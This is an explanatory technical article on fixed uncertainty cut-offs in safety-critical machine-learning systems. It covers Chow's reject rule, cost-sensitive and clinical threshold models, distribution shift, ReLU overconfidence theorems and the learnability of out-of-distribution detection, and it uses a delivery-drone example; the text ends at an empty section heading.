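# Fixed uncertainty cut-offs in safety-critical AI: how they fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the alternatives

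## Uncertainty scores, cut-offs and unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning models return an answer for every input, even when the answer is probably wrong. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, engineers often have the system compute an uncertainty score, a number for each input that should rise as the model becomes less reliable. The system acts on the model's output unless the score exceeds a cut-off, or threshold, in which case it brakes, lands, switches to another controller or calls a person. A fixed cut-off is one that engineers choose before deployment and apply unchanged to every input and situation. It takes little computation and is easy to audit, but work in robotics and safety engineering gives several reasons to think that it can itself cause harm, mainly when inputs no longer resemble the model's training data.

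A delivery drone can serve as an example. Its camera model sorts whatever lies ahead into five classes (open air, tree, building, wire, person) and gives each answer an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The drone lands as soon as the score exceeds 0.3. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is typical.

### How a model's doubt becomes a number

A classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among its classes. If it gives "tree" 0.9 and the other four classes 0.1 between them, that 0.1 can serve as the doubt score. (Some authors use the 0.9 instead and call it a confidence score.) This takes no extra computation, since the model already produces the probabilities. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons for distrusting the score. First, training rewards the model for right answers and only loosely for accurate probabilities, so a class given a probability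 of 99.9% need not be more likely to be right than one given 95%. Second, the classifier cannot output "none of the above". If the drone sees a construction crane, which belongs to none of its five classes, the probabilities for those five must still add up to 1. Adding a sixth class for everything else would not help much, because nobody has training data that covers everything else.

Another uncertainty score measures disagreement between models. Engineers train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and measure how far their predictions spread on each input. The networks tend to agree on images like the training images and to diverge on others. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a common way to reduce this, which is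 to run a single network repeatedly with random units switched off each time and use these versions in place of the ensemble. Rudner and Toner warn that members of an ensemble can share a mistake. If all five networks output "open air" for the crane, the disagreement score will be low even though they are wrong.

Other scores ignore the model's answer and measure how unusual the input is. A detector may measure the distance from the new image to the training images, or estimate how densely the training images cluster around it. It may also use a separate network trained to compress and rebuild the training images, and treat a poor rebuild (a large reconstruction error) as a sign that the new image is unusual. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) survey all these kinds of detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues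 (2021) observe in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a detector that runs separately from the model can be added to any existing system. However, such a detector cannot take account of the kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. It may flag an unusual input that the model gets right, such as a pink house that the drone's model may well classify correctly.

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data. For example, a bare branch and a wire can look identical on camera at a hundred metres, and a million more such pictures will not separate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training pictures would supply, as with the crane. The distinction is useful but somewhat imprecise. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something new can reduce aleatoric uncertainty (a depth sensor might tell the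 branch from the wire), and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms for too many different concepts. The distinction matters for cut-offs because the highest class probability drops where classes overlap, so it tracks uncertainty about branches and wires much better than uncertainty about cranes.

### What the cut-off does with the score

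During operation, a component called a runtime monitor compares the uncertainty score *u*(*x*) for each input *x* with the cut-off τ. The system uses the model's output if *u*(*x*) ≤ τ and otherwise abstains, meaning that it declines to use the output.

Suppose the drone takes 1,000 images on a test route and the doubt score is at or below the cut-off, τ = 0.3, on 940 of them. Its coverage, the share of inputs on which it uses the model's output, is 94%. If the model is wrong on 47 of those 940, its selective error, the error rate on the inputs it covers, is 5%. Those 47 errors are missed alarms, because the cut-off didn't block them. If the model was right on 40 of the 60 blocked images, those 40 are false alarms. Lowering τ to 0.2 reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective error if outputs with higher scores are more likely to be wrong.

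A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In Rudner and Toner's example, if a classifier gives a set of eye scans an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of them should show disease. If the drone's scores were calibrated, answers with a doubt of 0.3 would be wrong three times in ten, and the cut-off would correspond to a known chance of error. Engineers also use "calibration" to mean setting a score or a cut-off with examples held out of training. One version, conformal calibration, gives a mathematical bound on the error rate if new examples are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering the old and new examples together would not change their joint probability.

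"Fixed" can apply to three different quantities, and when conditions change, keeping one constant doesn't keep the others constant. The drone's designers fixed a score value, 0.3. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) gives two ways to choose such a value. If the score is a lower bound on the error, engineers can set the cut-off to the largest error the task can tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, they can use a high quantile of the scores on validation data, such as the value that 95% of the scores fall below. A drone with that quantile rule rejects 5% of its images as long as its flights resemble the validation flights, but at dusk the same cut-off rejects a different share.

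The designers could instead keep the rejected share constant, continually recomputing the cut-off so that the drone always rejects the most uncertain 5% of images. It would then reject one image in twenty on a clear morning, and also one in twenty in fog thick enough to make half its answers wrong. Or they could decide how much worse a collision is than a needless landing, say a hundred times, and use that ratio to set a cut-off on the probability of error. That cut-off can stay the same at dusk if the score still equals the probability of error, which may not be true in an unfamiliar scene.

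*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule is optimal whether designers set a penalty for abstaining, a ceiling on selective error or a floor on coverage. The rule accepts an input when its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it when the loss is above. With a penalty for abstaining, the threshold equals the penalty. With a ceiling or a floor, the right threshold depends on the mix of inputs, so one that was optimal on the test route can be wrong on the next route even if the score itself is sound.

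### When inputs are unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the one that produced the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training or calibration and the mix in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main types, partly with the example of a delivery drone. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a drone trained on daytime pictures flies at night. An example of label shift is a pedestrian detector being moved to a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, the relation between input and right answer changes, as when worn motors respond differently to the same command.

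Sinha and colleagues also note that there is no agreed, precise definition of out-of-distribution data. Part of the difficulty is deciding which distribution is meant, because the training data may not fully cover the operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers undertake that the system will work. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese road sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it because so few training images contained it. The rare sign is a bigger problem for a safety case because the car's makers undertook to handle it.

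### Fallbacks

The fallback is whatever the system does once the score crosses the cut-off. In a clinic, the model usually withholds its answer and a doctor reads the scan. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) groups this handover with fuses and boiler valves, which keep a system safe when it fails. A moving robot has less time to wait for a person's help. The robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) steers by neural network in familiar surroundings and reverts to a safe baseline behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

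A machine can also stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to do this: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power left on. The choice matters because a loss of power may release a load or destabilise the robot, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

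### The argument against one fixed number

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) pointed out that errors in one component carry through the system from sensor to motor, so safe software has to account for each error's ultimate effect. Sinha and colleagues turned this into a research agenda for unfamiliar inputs, without offering an algorithm or an experiment. They ask roboticists to judge such inputs by their effect on the whole system, whereas machine-learning researchers had mostly measured the loss of accuracy in a single model. Unlike a classifier, which may decline to answer, a robot "must always choose an action", even while its monitor is raising an alarm. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback together. They regard monitors as central to safe operation but argue that measuring a model's uncertainty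 is not enough on its own.

Put together with related work, this yields an argument against the fixed cut-off that consists of four separate claims:

1. A model can be wrong on an unfamiliar input and still score as confident, so that the error passes the cut-off.
2. A shift can move all the scores at once, so that the fallback fires everywhere.
3. The fallback may be dangerous in the state in which it fires.
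4. The costs of acting and of stopping vary with the situation, so no single number suits every case.

In 2016, Varshney gave a geometric explanation for confident errors. A classifier draws boundaries between its classes, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. This is reasonable where training data is plentiful, because the boundary runs where the classes overlap. Far from the data, the boundary's position depends on little more than the type of model the engineers chose, and Varshney calls distance from it "fairly meaningless". The crane may lie deep inside the region for open air, with a doubt score of 0.03. He advised abandoning the usual trigger in such regions and sending rare combinations of features to a person every time, which requires a separate way to detect that they are rare.

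A change in conditions can shift every score at once. Suppose that at dusk every image loses contrast and every doubt score rises by 0.25. An image that scored 0.1 at noon now scores 0.35, which is above the cut-off, so every drone in the fleet lands, even though the ranking of images from least to most doubtful hasn't changed. These landings are false alarms if the model still works at dusk. Even if it doesn't, and each landing is justified, the operator has to deal with the whole fleet coming down at once. Scores can also fall, in which case the fallback is never triggered. Rabanser lists both outcomes among the hazards of shift. Sinha and colleagues add that errors of this kind persist. A vision model that fails in the dark fails on image after image, and a rule that evaluates each image separately cannot distinguish this from occasional harmless errors.

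Even with a perfect uncertainty score, a fallback can create a new hazard. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone landing on a busy road. Similarly, a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats a humanoid's emergency stop as a manoeuvre that must end in a minimum risk condition, a stable state with acceptable remaining risk (for a car, standing at the roadside). Whether the manoeuvre succeeds depends on the robot's starting posture and the controller that carries it out. The postures from which it would succeed resemble a recovery set, the states in which a system can stay safe without the component that has failed. The paper's remedy keeps a fixed cut-off but applies it to the estimated probability that a stop begun now would succeed. The danger of the fallback is therefore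 an argument against relying on a cut-off on the model's uncertainty alone, and a much weaker argument against cut-offs in general.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting failure and deciding whether to intervene are different problems. An accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late for the robot to recover, but even a mediocre predictor can be worth having if it raises the alarm while the problem is still easy to fix.

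Sinha and colleagues point out that failing to detect an unfamiliar bird far away matters less than failing to detect a tree close by, but a cut-off on uncertainty treats the two alike if the uncertainty is equal. The consequences of stopping also vary. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show that the acceptable number of false alarms for a robot depends on how often it fails, how much time an early stop saves and how disruptive a restart is, so the same monitor at the same setting can be worth using in one job and not in another.

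*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same point to software agents that work through a task in steps. More doubt is acceptable in a search than in a final answer, but a static threshold "forces a uniform risk tolerance". The paper's method still uses a static threshold, because varying it from step to step would typically require training another model to set it. That model would also have to handle unfamiliar inputs.

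## When a single cut-off is the best rule

Under certain conditions, no other rule performs better than a fixed cut-off. The proof comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked in the 1950s on machines that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and Chow asked when the machine should decline to name one. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints the two papers, from 1957 and 1970, that answer this question.

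### Chow's reject rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining (Chow's word is rejecting) costs *r*. Call the highest class probability for an input *m*. If the machine answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − *m*. Any other class is less probable and would cost more. Abstaining costs *r* whatever the truth is. The machine should therefore abstain when 1 − *m* > *r*, or equivalently when

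*m* < 1 − *r*.

The delivery drone's doubt score is 1 − *m*, where *m* is the highest class probability. Its cut-off of 0.3 is right if landing is three tenths as bad as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is a hundred times as bad as landing, the cut-off should be 0.01. With five classes, *m* is always at least 0.2, so the doubt score is at most 0.8, and landing is never the better choice if it is more than 0.8 times as bad as a wrong answer.

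Chow also proved that no rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. A rule that abstains equally often but on different inputs must answer some inputs whose doubt is above the cut-off and abstain on an equal share whose doubt is below it. Swapping the two groups reduces errors without changing how often the machine abstains. A more elaborate rule that also uses the input itself gains nothing, because the true class probabilities already include all the information the input provides about the class.

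The 1970 paper works out how each further abstention affects the number of errors and right answers. The machine misclassifies three in ten of the inputs that fall exactly at a cut-off of 0.3, so abstaining on ten more of them prevents about three errors and loses seven right answers. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes. Readings from one are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and readings from the other between 0.5 and 2.5. Only readings between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. They make up three eighths of the total, and the better guess is wrong on a third of them. If *r* is below 1/3, the machine should abstain on all of them and will make no errors. If *r* is above 1/3, it should answer everything and accept an error rate of one eighth.

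Franc and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is the best way to decide when to use even a mediocre classifier, provided the score measures that classifier's own expected loss on each input. A score that only ranks inputs in the same order as their expected loss is enough if the designers have another way to set the cut-off.

### Two actions and two kinds of mistake

Chow's simple version charges the same for every error. A car that must either brake or continue can make two quite different mistakes. Let C_FP be the cost of braking needlessly (a false positive), C_FN the cost of failing to brake for an obstacle (a false negative) and *p* the probability that there is an obstacle. Braking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The car should brake when *p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and collecting the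 terms in *p* gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out this derivation, drawing on *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). The usual cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If one is much worse, it may be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

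The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so designers don't have to put a price on an injury. They do have to say how many needless stops would be as bad as one missed obstacle. If correct decisions also have costs, C_FP is the extra cost of braking rather than continuing when the road is clear, and C_FN is the extra cost of continuing rather than braking when it isn't.

### Treatment and testing thresholds

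Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer published a rule for this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate it in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating one who does not. Treating and not treating have the same expected value when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), and the doctor should treat when the probability is higher. Multiplying top and bottom by *H* gives *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is the braking formula with *H* as the loss from acting needlessly and *B* as the loss from failing to act.

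*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which splits the single threshold in two. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and treat only if the result is positive. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) finds both thresholds by comparing the expected loss from each choice. The expected loss is *pB* for not treating and (1 − *p*)*H* for treating. For testing, it is *pB* times the share of sick patients the test misses, plus (1 − *p*)*H* times the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, plus the loss from the test itself.

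Suppose that *B* is nine times *H*, so the plain treatment threshold is 10%, and that a free and harmless test is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. The two thresholds are then 1.2% and 50%. Below 1.2%, even a positive result would leave the probability of disease under 10%, and above 50%, even a negative result would leave it over 10%, so the test could not change the decision. If the test instead does a tenth as much harm as a needless treatment, it is worth doing only when the probability of disease is between 2.4% and 44%.

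Chow's rule takes the same form when there are only two classes. The highest probability is below 1 − *r* exactly when *p* lies between *r* and 1 − *r*, so one cut-off on doubt is equivalent to two cut-offs on *p*, and a person examines the cases between them.

### The probabilities must be right

All these results assume that the true probabilities are known. Chow warned in 1957 that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get. A neural network's stated probabilities are also often inaccurate. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most work on abstention has assumed that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data.

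Two of the objections to fixed cut-offs describe ways this condition can fail. A model can be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar input, and a shift can move every score at once. A uniform shift can be corrected by moving the cut-off. When dusk adds 0.25 to all the drone's doubt scores, raising the cut-off by 0.25 restores the old decisions. The crane is harder to correct because its doubt score of 0.03 puts it in the wrong place in the ranking, and a cut-off low enough to catch it would also block every sound answer with a higher score. Recalibrating the probabilities may not help either, since Rabanser finds that calibration alone cannot correct ranking errors.

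Label shift is a change in how common each class is. Elkan shows how to correct the probabilities for it, assuming that examples within each class look the same as before. The new odds for an input are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If a pedestrian detector was trained on scenes of which 1% contained a pedestrian, and now works where 5% do, an image that scored 0.02 should now score 0.096. The cut-off can stay the same as long as somebody knows the new base rate and corrects the probabilities.

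### The costs must be known and constant

Franc and colleagues note that the loss from abstaining is hard to state when it is measured in different physical units from the loss from an error. Estimates can also differ widely, as they do for tuberculosis treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, whose intuitive threshold for treating was 52.5%. The threshold calculated from published figures on the harms of the disease and of the drugs was 2.7%. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, 2.7% means that treating a sick patient does 36 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, while 52.5% means that it does slightly less good than harm. One explanation in the review is that clinicians count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease.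 If so, clinicians and the people calculating the threshold could agree on every probability and still set very different cut-offs.

It is also easy to count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula requires the value of each outcome to be independent of its probability, and that doctors break this rule when they define a disease by the events that treatment should prevent. A car's designers would make a similar mistake if they let *p* be the probability of a collision and also reduced C_FN because many obstacles never get hit.

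A separate condition is that costs stay the same from case to case. Ling and Sheng assume in a footnote that a given mistake costs the same for every example. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list comparable restrictions in the 1975 medical model: a single illness, a well-defined and effective treatment, and a cost of treatment that is the same for sick and healthy patients. Ordinary cases support the objection that this condition fails because the costs of acting and of stopping vary with the situation. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, while approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and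 a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%. One of the tuberculosis studies reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues presented clinicians with hypothetical patients with HIV. The clinicians' choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable inpatient and 3.4% for an unstable one, for whom a missed diagnosis is far more dangerous.

Now suppose the penalty for missing an obstacle is always 100. The penalty for needless braking is 1 on an empty road, but 10 when a lorry is close behind. The estimated probability of an obstacle, based on the camera image, is 0.05.

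| Behind the car | Cost of needless braking | Cut-off | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of braking | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/101 = 0.0099 | 5 | 0.95 | Brake |
| Lorry | 10 | 10/110 = 0.091 | 5 | 9.5 | Continue |

The same probability, even if it is exactly right, calls for opposite actions. (The table assumes that braking costs nothing when there really is an obstacle. If the lorry makes braking cost 10 in that case too, braking saves only 90, and the cut-off becomes 0.10.)

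The rule behind both rows is to choose the action with the least expected loss. If *L*(*a*, *y*, *s*) is the loss from action *a* when the truth is *y* and the situation is *s*, the system should pick the *a* that minimises

Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) × *L*(*a*, *y*, *s*), summed over all possible truths *y*.

With two actions and two possible truths, the difference between the actions' expected losses is a straight line in *p* that crosses zero once, at the cut-off. If *L* does not depend on *s*, the cut-off is the same in every situation, so a fixed cut-off gives the least expected loss. Otherwise, each situation has its own cut-off. A third action, such as braking gently, can add another cut-off. Some designers prefer to give extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of minimising the average loss.

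### The fallback must always be available at the same price

A character that Chow's machine rejected could be scanned again or inspected by a person, which took about the same effort whichever character it was. Some object that robots are different because a fallback may itself be dangerous. If the harm from a drone's wrong answer is scored as 100, and the harm from landing as 1 over a field but 60 over a busy road, the best cut-off on doubt rises from 0.01 over the field to 0.6 over the road. If there is nowhere to land, the system has to choose among its other actions.

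For every rejection to impose the same burden, one rejection must also not make another harder to handle. A clerk can inspect ten doubtful cheques an hour with the same effort for each, but not a thousand. The drone fleet that lands all at once at dusk breaks this condition even if each landing is safe.

### The case for keeping one number

A fixed cut-off can still be the best rule available when the loss from an error varies, because the system may be unable to detect which situation it is in. Suppose the car has no rear sensor and a lorry is close behind a fifth of the time, whatever the camera reports. The average loss from needless braking is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and the best cut-off is 2.8/102.8, or 0.027. This car acts differently from one that can detect the lorry only when the obstacle probability is between 0.0099 and 0.091. At 0.05 it always brakes, with an average loss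 of 2.66, compared with 1.76 for the car that can detect the lorry. If the camera is nearly always close to certain either way, few cases fall inside that range, so using a fixed cut-off adds little to the average loss.

A cut-off that changes with the situation can also fail in new ways. If a rear sensor reports a lorry that isn't there, the cut-off jumps from 0.0099 to 0.091, and a car with an obstacle probability of 0.05 carries on when it should brake. With the single cut-off of 0.027, it would have braked. An auditor of the changing cut-off has to check the sensor and the cost assigned to every situation, as well as the obstacle probabilities.

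With a single cut-off, engineers can replay recorded scores, count the missed alarms and false alarms, and repeat the count at a slightly different setting. Chow showed in a 1970 paper that, if the probabilities are right, the rejection rates at all cut-offs up to the chosen one determine the error rate. In the example with the two overlapping classes, rejections fall from three eighths to zero as the cut-off passes 1/3, so the error rate above that point must be 1/3 × 3/8, or one eighth. Counting rejections takes little work, whereas finding errors usually takes a person. Engineers can therefore inspect a modest sample of answers to see whether the actual error rate matches the calculated one. If it doesn't, the probabilities are wrong. A single cut-off that anyone can test in this way is also easier to certify than a rule with a different cut-off for every situation.

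## What can be proved about cut-offs on unfamiliar inputs

Chow's proof assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. Later work drops that assumption and lets inputs come from a source the designers never sampled. Most of the results are negative, and the positive ones depend on something extra, such as a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, an early look at the new inputs, or a person to ask.

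### No guarantee without a link to deployment

The simplest negative result takes only a few lines to prove. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that if no assumption links the validation data to deployment, the inputs in deployment could all be ones that produce wrong outputs that pass the cut-off. Every accepted output would then be wrong, however low the error rate was in validation. The proof needs at least one such input to exist, and validation usually finds a few. The delivery drone's cut-off missed 47 errors on the test route, so on a route made up only of those 47 scenes, it would accept a wrong output every time.

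Any rule that engineers freeze before deployment, not just a single-number cut-off, fails in the same way if it accepts even one wrong answer, so this result gives no reason to prefer a more elaborate frozen rule. A guarantee requires an assumption about deployment, for example that accepted outputs are wrong as often in use as in validation. Conformal calibration instead assumes exchangeability.

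Real deployments are rarely so extreme, and a mixture calculation gives a better idea of the danger. Suppose that a cut-off accepts 90% of familiar inputs, with 1% error among those it accepts, and 50% of unfamiliar inputs, with 60% error. (These figures are invented.) If a share *q* of all inputs is unfamiliar, the error rate among accepted outputs is

(0.009(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*) / (0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*).

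| Unfamiliar share of inputs | Coverage | Error among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 88% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 82% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 70% | 22% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% |

When a fifth of inputs are unfamiliar, 1,000 inputs include 800 familiar ones and 200 unfamiliar ones. The cut-off accepts 720 of the familiar inputs, and the model gets about 7 of those wrong. It also accepts 100 of the unfamiliar inputs, and the model gets 60 of those wrong. That makes 67 errors in 820 accepted outputs, or about 8%. The cut-off helps, since it rejects unfamiliar inputs five times as often as familiar ones, but the unfamiliar inputs it accepts cause nearly 90% of the errors. To hold the error rate at 2%, it would have to accept only about 6% of unfamiliar inputs.

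Prakash and colleagues also prove that a rule based on a single score can be perfect only if inputs with the same score always require the same decision. If a clear sky and a construction crane both have a doubt score of 0.03, the drone must treat them alike, and it will be wrong about one of them. This is compatible with the proof by Franc and colleagues that a cut-off is the best way to use a good score, because even the best rule can perform poorly.

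Combining several measures can identify the kind of failure better than confidence alone, but the gain is sometimes very small. Prakash and colleagues tested this with four models that answer questions about images, using 58,440 answers from four benchmarks. They ran each question again with a degraded image, with a blank image, and with prompts that tested whether the model had connected the words to the picture. They computed three measures of instability from the resulting changes. A classifier using these measures identified the kind of failure with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.78 for the model's confidence alone. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation.) Some of that gain came from recognising the benchmark, since each one tends to produce its own kind of mistake. Within single benchmarks the gain ranged from 0.002 to 0.135.

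The same measures did not help decide when to abstain. Three simple formulas for combining them with the confidence score all made the score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For one model, AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 even with the best formula. A combination learned from data might do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Why the scores fail far from the training data

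Varshney's geometric account of confident errors has a precise counterpart for ReLU networks, long a standard design for image classifiers. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input moves farther away in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

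The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the raw score for every class is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward in a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back, so it must eventually stay in a single region. There the raw scores change in proportion to distance, and the class with the largest slope gains a growing lead over the others. Softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, then gives that class a probability approaching 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is a very mild condition for a trained network.

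Suppose the drone's five classes have equal raw scores at some point, and beyond it one class's lead over each of the other four grows by one unit for every unit of distance *t*. The doubt score is then 4e^(−*t*) / (1 + 4e^(−*t*)), which is 0.60 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at 3, 0.03 at 5 and 0.0002 at 10. Beyond a distance of about 2.2, the score is below the cut-off of 0.3 and the input is accepted. A lower cut-off only increases that distance, as does dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a network.

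A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each raw score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and the bumps fade with distance. Far from the data, all the raw scores therefore approach zero and the probabilities become equal. With five classes, the doubt score would approach 0.8 and the drone would land. The failure therefore comes from the combination of the network and the score, and a fixed cut-off on a different model's doubt score could work well at the same distance.

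The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image can't move outward for ever. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident, then bringing the values back into the permitted range. On all four of their image datasets, the network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98% of the resulting images.

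They also trained networks to be unsure about noise, including the most misleading images close to each noise image. This training nearly eliminated the problem on three of the datasets and halved it on the fourth. It helped less with unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training set. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 76% on photographs from the related CIFAR-100, with or without this training.

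In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà prove a weaker but broader result that includes ensembles, which might seem safer because their members can disagree. They increase one feature of the input, such as a patient's weight, without limit and hold the others constant. Four common uncertainty scores then settle at fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance between members, the entropy of their average prediction (how evenly it spreads over the classes), and mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

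The reason is much the same as before. As the patient's record becomes more absurd, each network ends up in one region, its raw scores go to plus or minus infinity, and its probabilities stop changing. Any uncertainty score computed from the networks' probabilities therefore levels off, although we would want it to keep rising.

The level can be high or low. If three members of an ensemble settle on one class and two on another, the average gives the leading class 0.6, and a cut-off of 0.3 on doubt rejects everything further out in that direction. If all five settle on the same class, the cut-off accepts everything there. Engineers cannot tell from the theorem which will happen. The theorem also requires every feature to affect every class's raw score in the final region, and this can fail along some decision boundaries. In tests on artificial two-dimensional data, flat areas were less obvious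 in an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse than in an ordinary one. The proof does not extend to categorical features, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it holds for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that many newer networks use.

### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

These particular theorems do not apply to a detector separate from the classifier, but such a detector has the more basic difficulty of recognising kinds of input it has seen no examples of. Fang, Li and colleagues study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the training data grow. The rate of improvement must be the same for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources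 under consideration.

If any pair is allowed, detection is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A plain grey image might show an overcast sky or the side of a crane. The drone should accept such images if nearly all of those it meets in use are sky, and reject them if nearly all are cranes. It cannot learn which case applies from the training images, however many there are, because they contain only sky.

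Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for a broad range of detectors whose VC dimension is finite. VC dimension measures the flexibility of a set of rules, as the size of the largest collection of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification a finite value normally guarantees that learning works, and common neural networks have one. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (Digital images do meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that it is little comfort.)

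Detection is more feasible when designers can narrow down the sources of the inputs. If the list of possible familiar sources is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule is close to the best for every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed on images that clearly differ from the training set in both content and style, but that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

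*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves a conjecture from the earlier work that finite VC dimension is sufficient for learnability whenever a perfect detector exists. It also shows that, if a fifth of inputs are unfamiliar, no learning rule can keep its expected error below 16% for every pair of non-overlapping familiar and unfamiliar sources. Simply accepting every input would give an error of 20%. The limit arises because a finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and an unfamiliar source could occupy any of them.

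Suppose, however, that engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts an input only if it is within τ of some training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. This detector uses a fixed cut-off on distance, so the impossibility theorems do not rule out all fixed cut-offs. The usual cut-off on doubt lacks a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To establish one, engineers would have to find a way of representing images that reliably places cranes further from the training set than any ordinary view of the sky, and they would have to know that it does so before seeing a crane. The detector would also reject the pink house, because the guarantee covers whether an input is familiar, not whether the system would get it wrong.

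### Guarantees from seeing the new inputs

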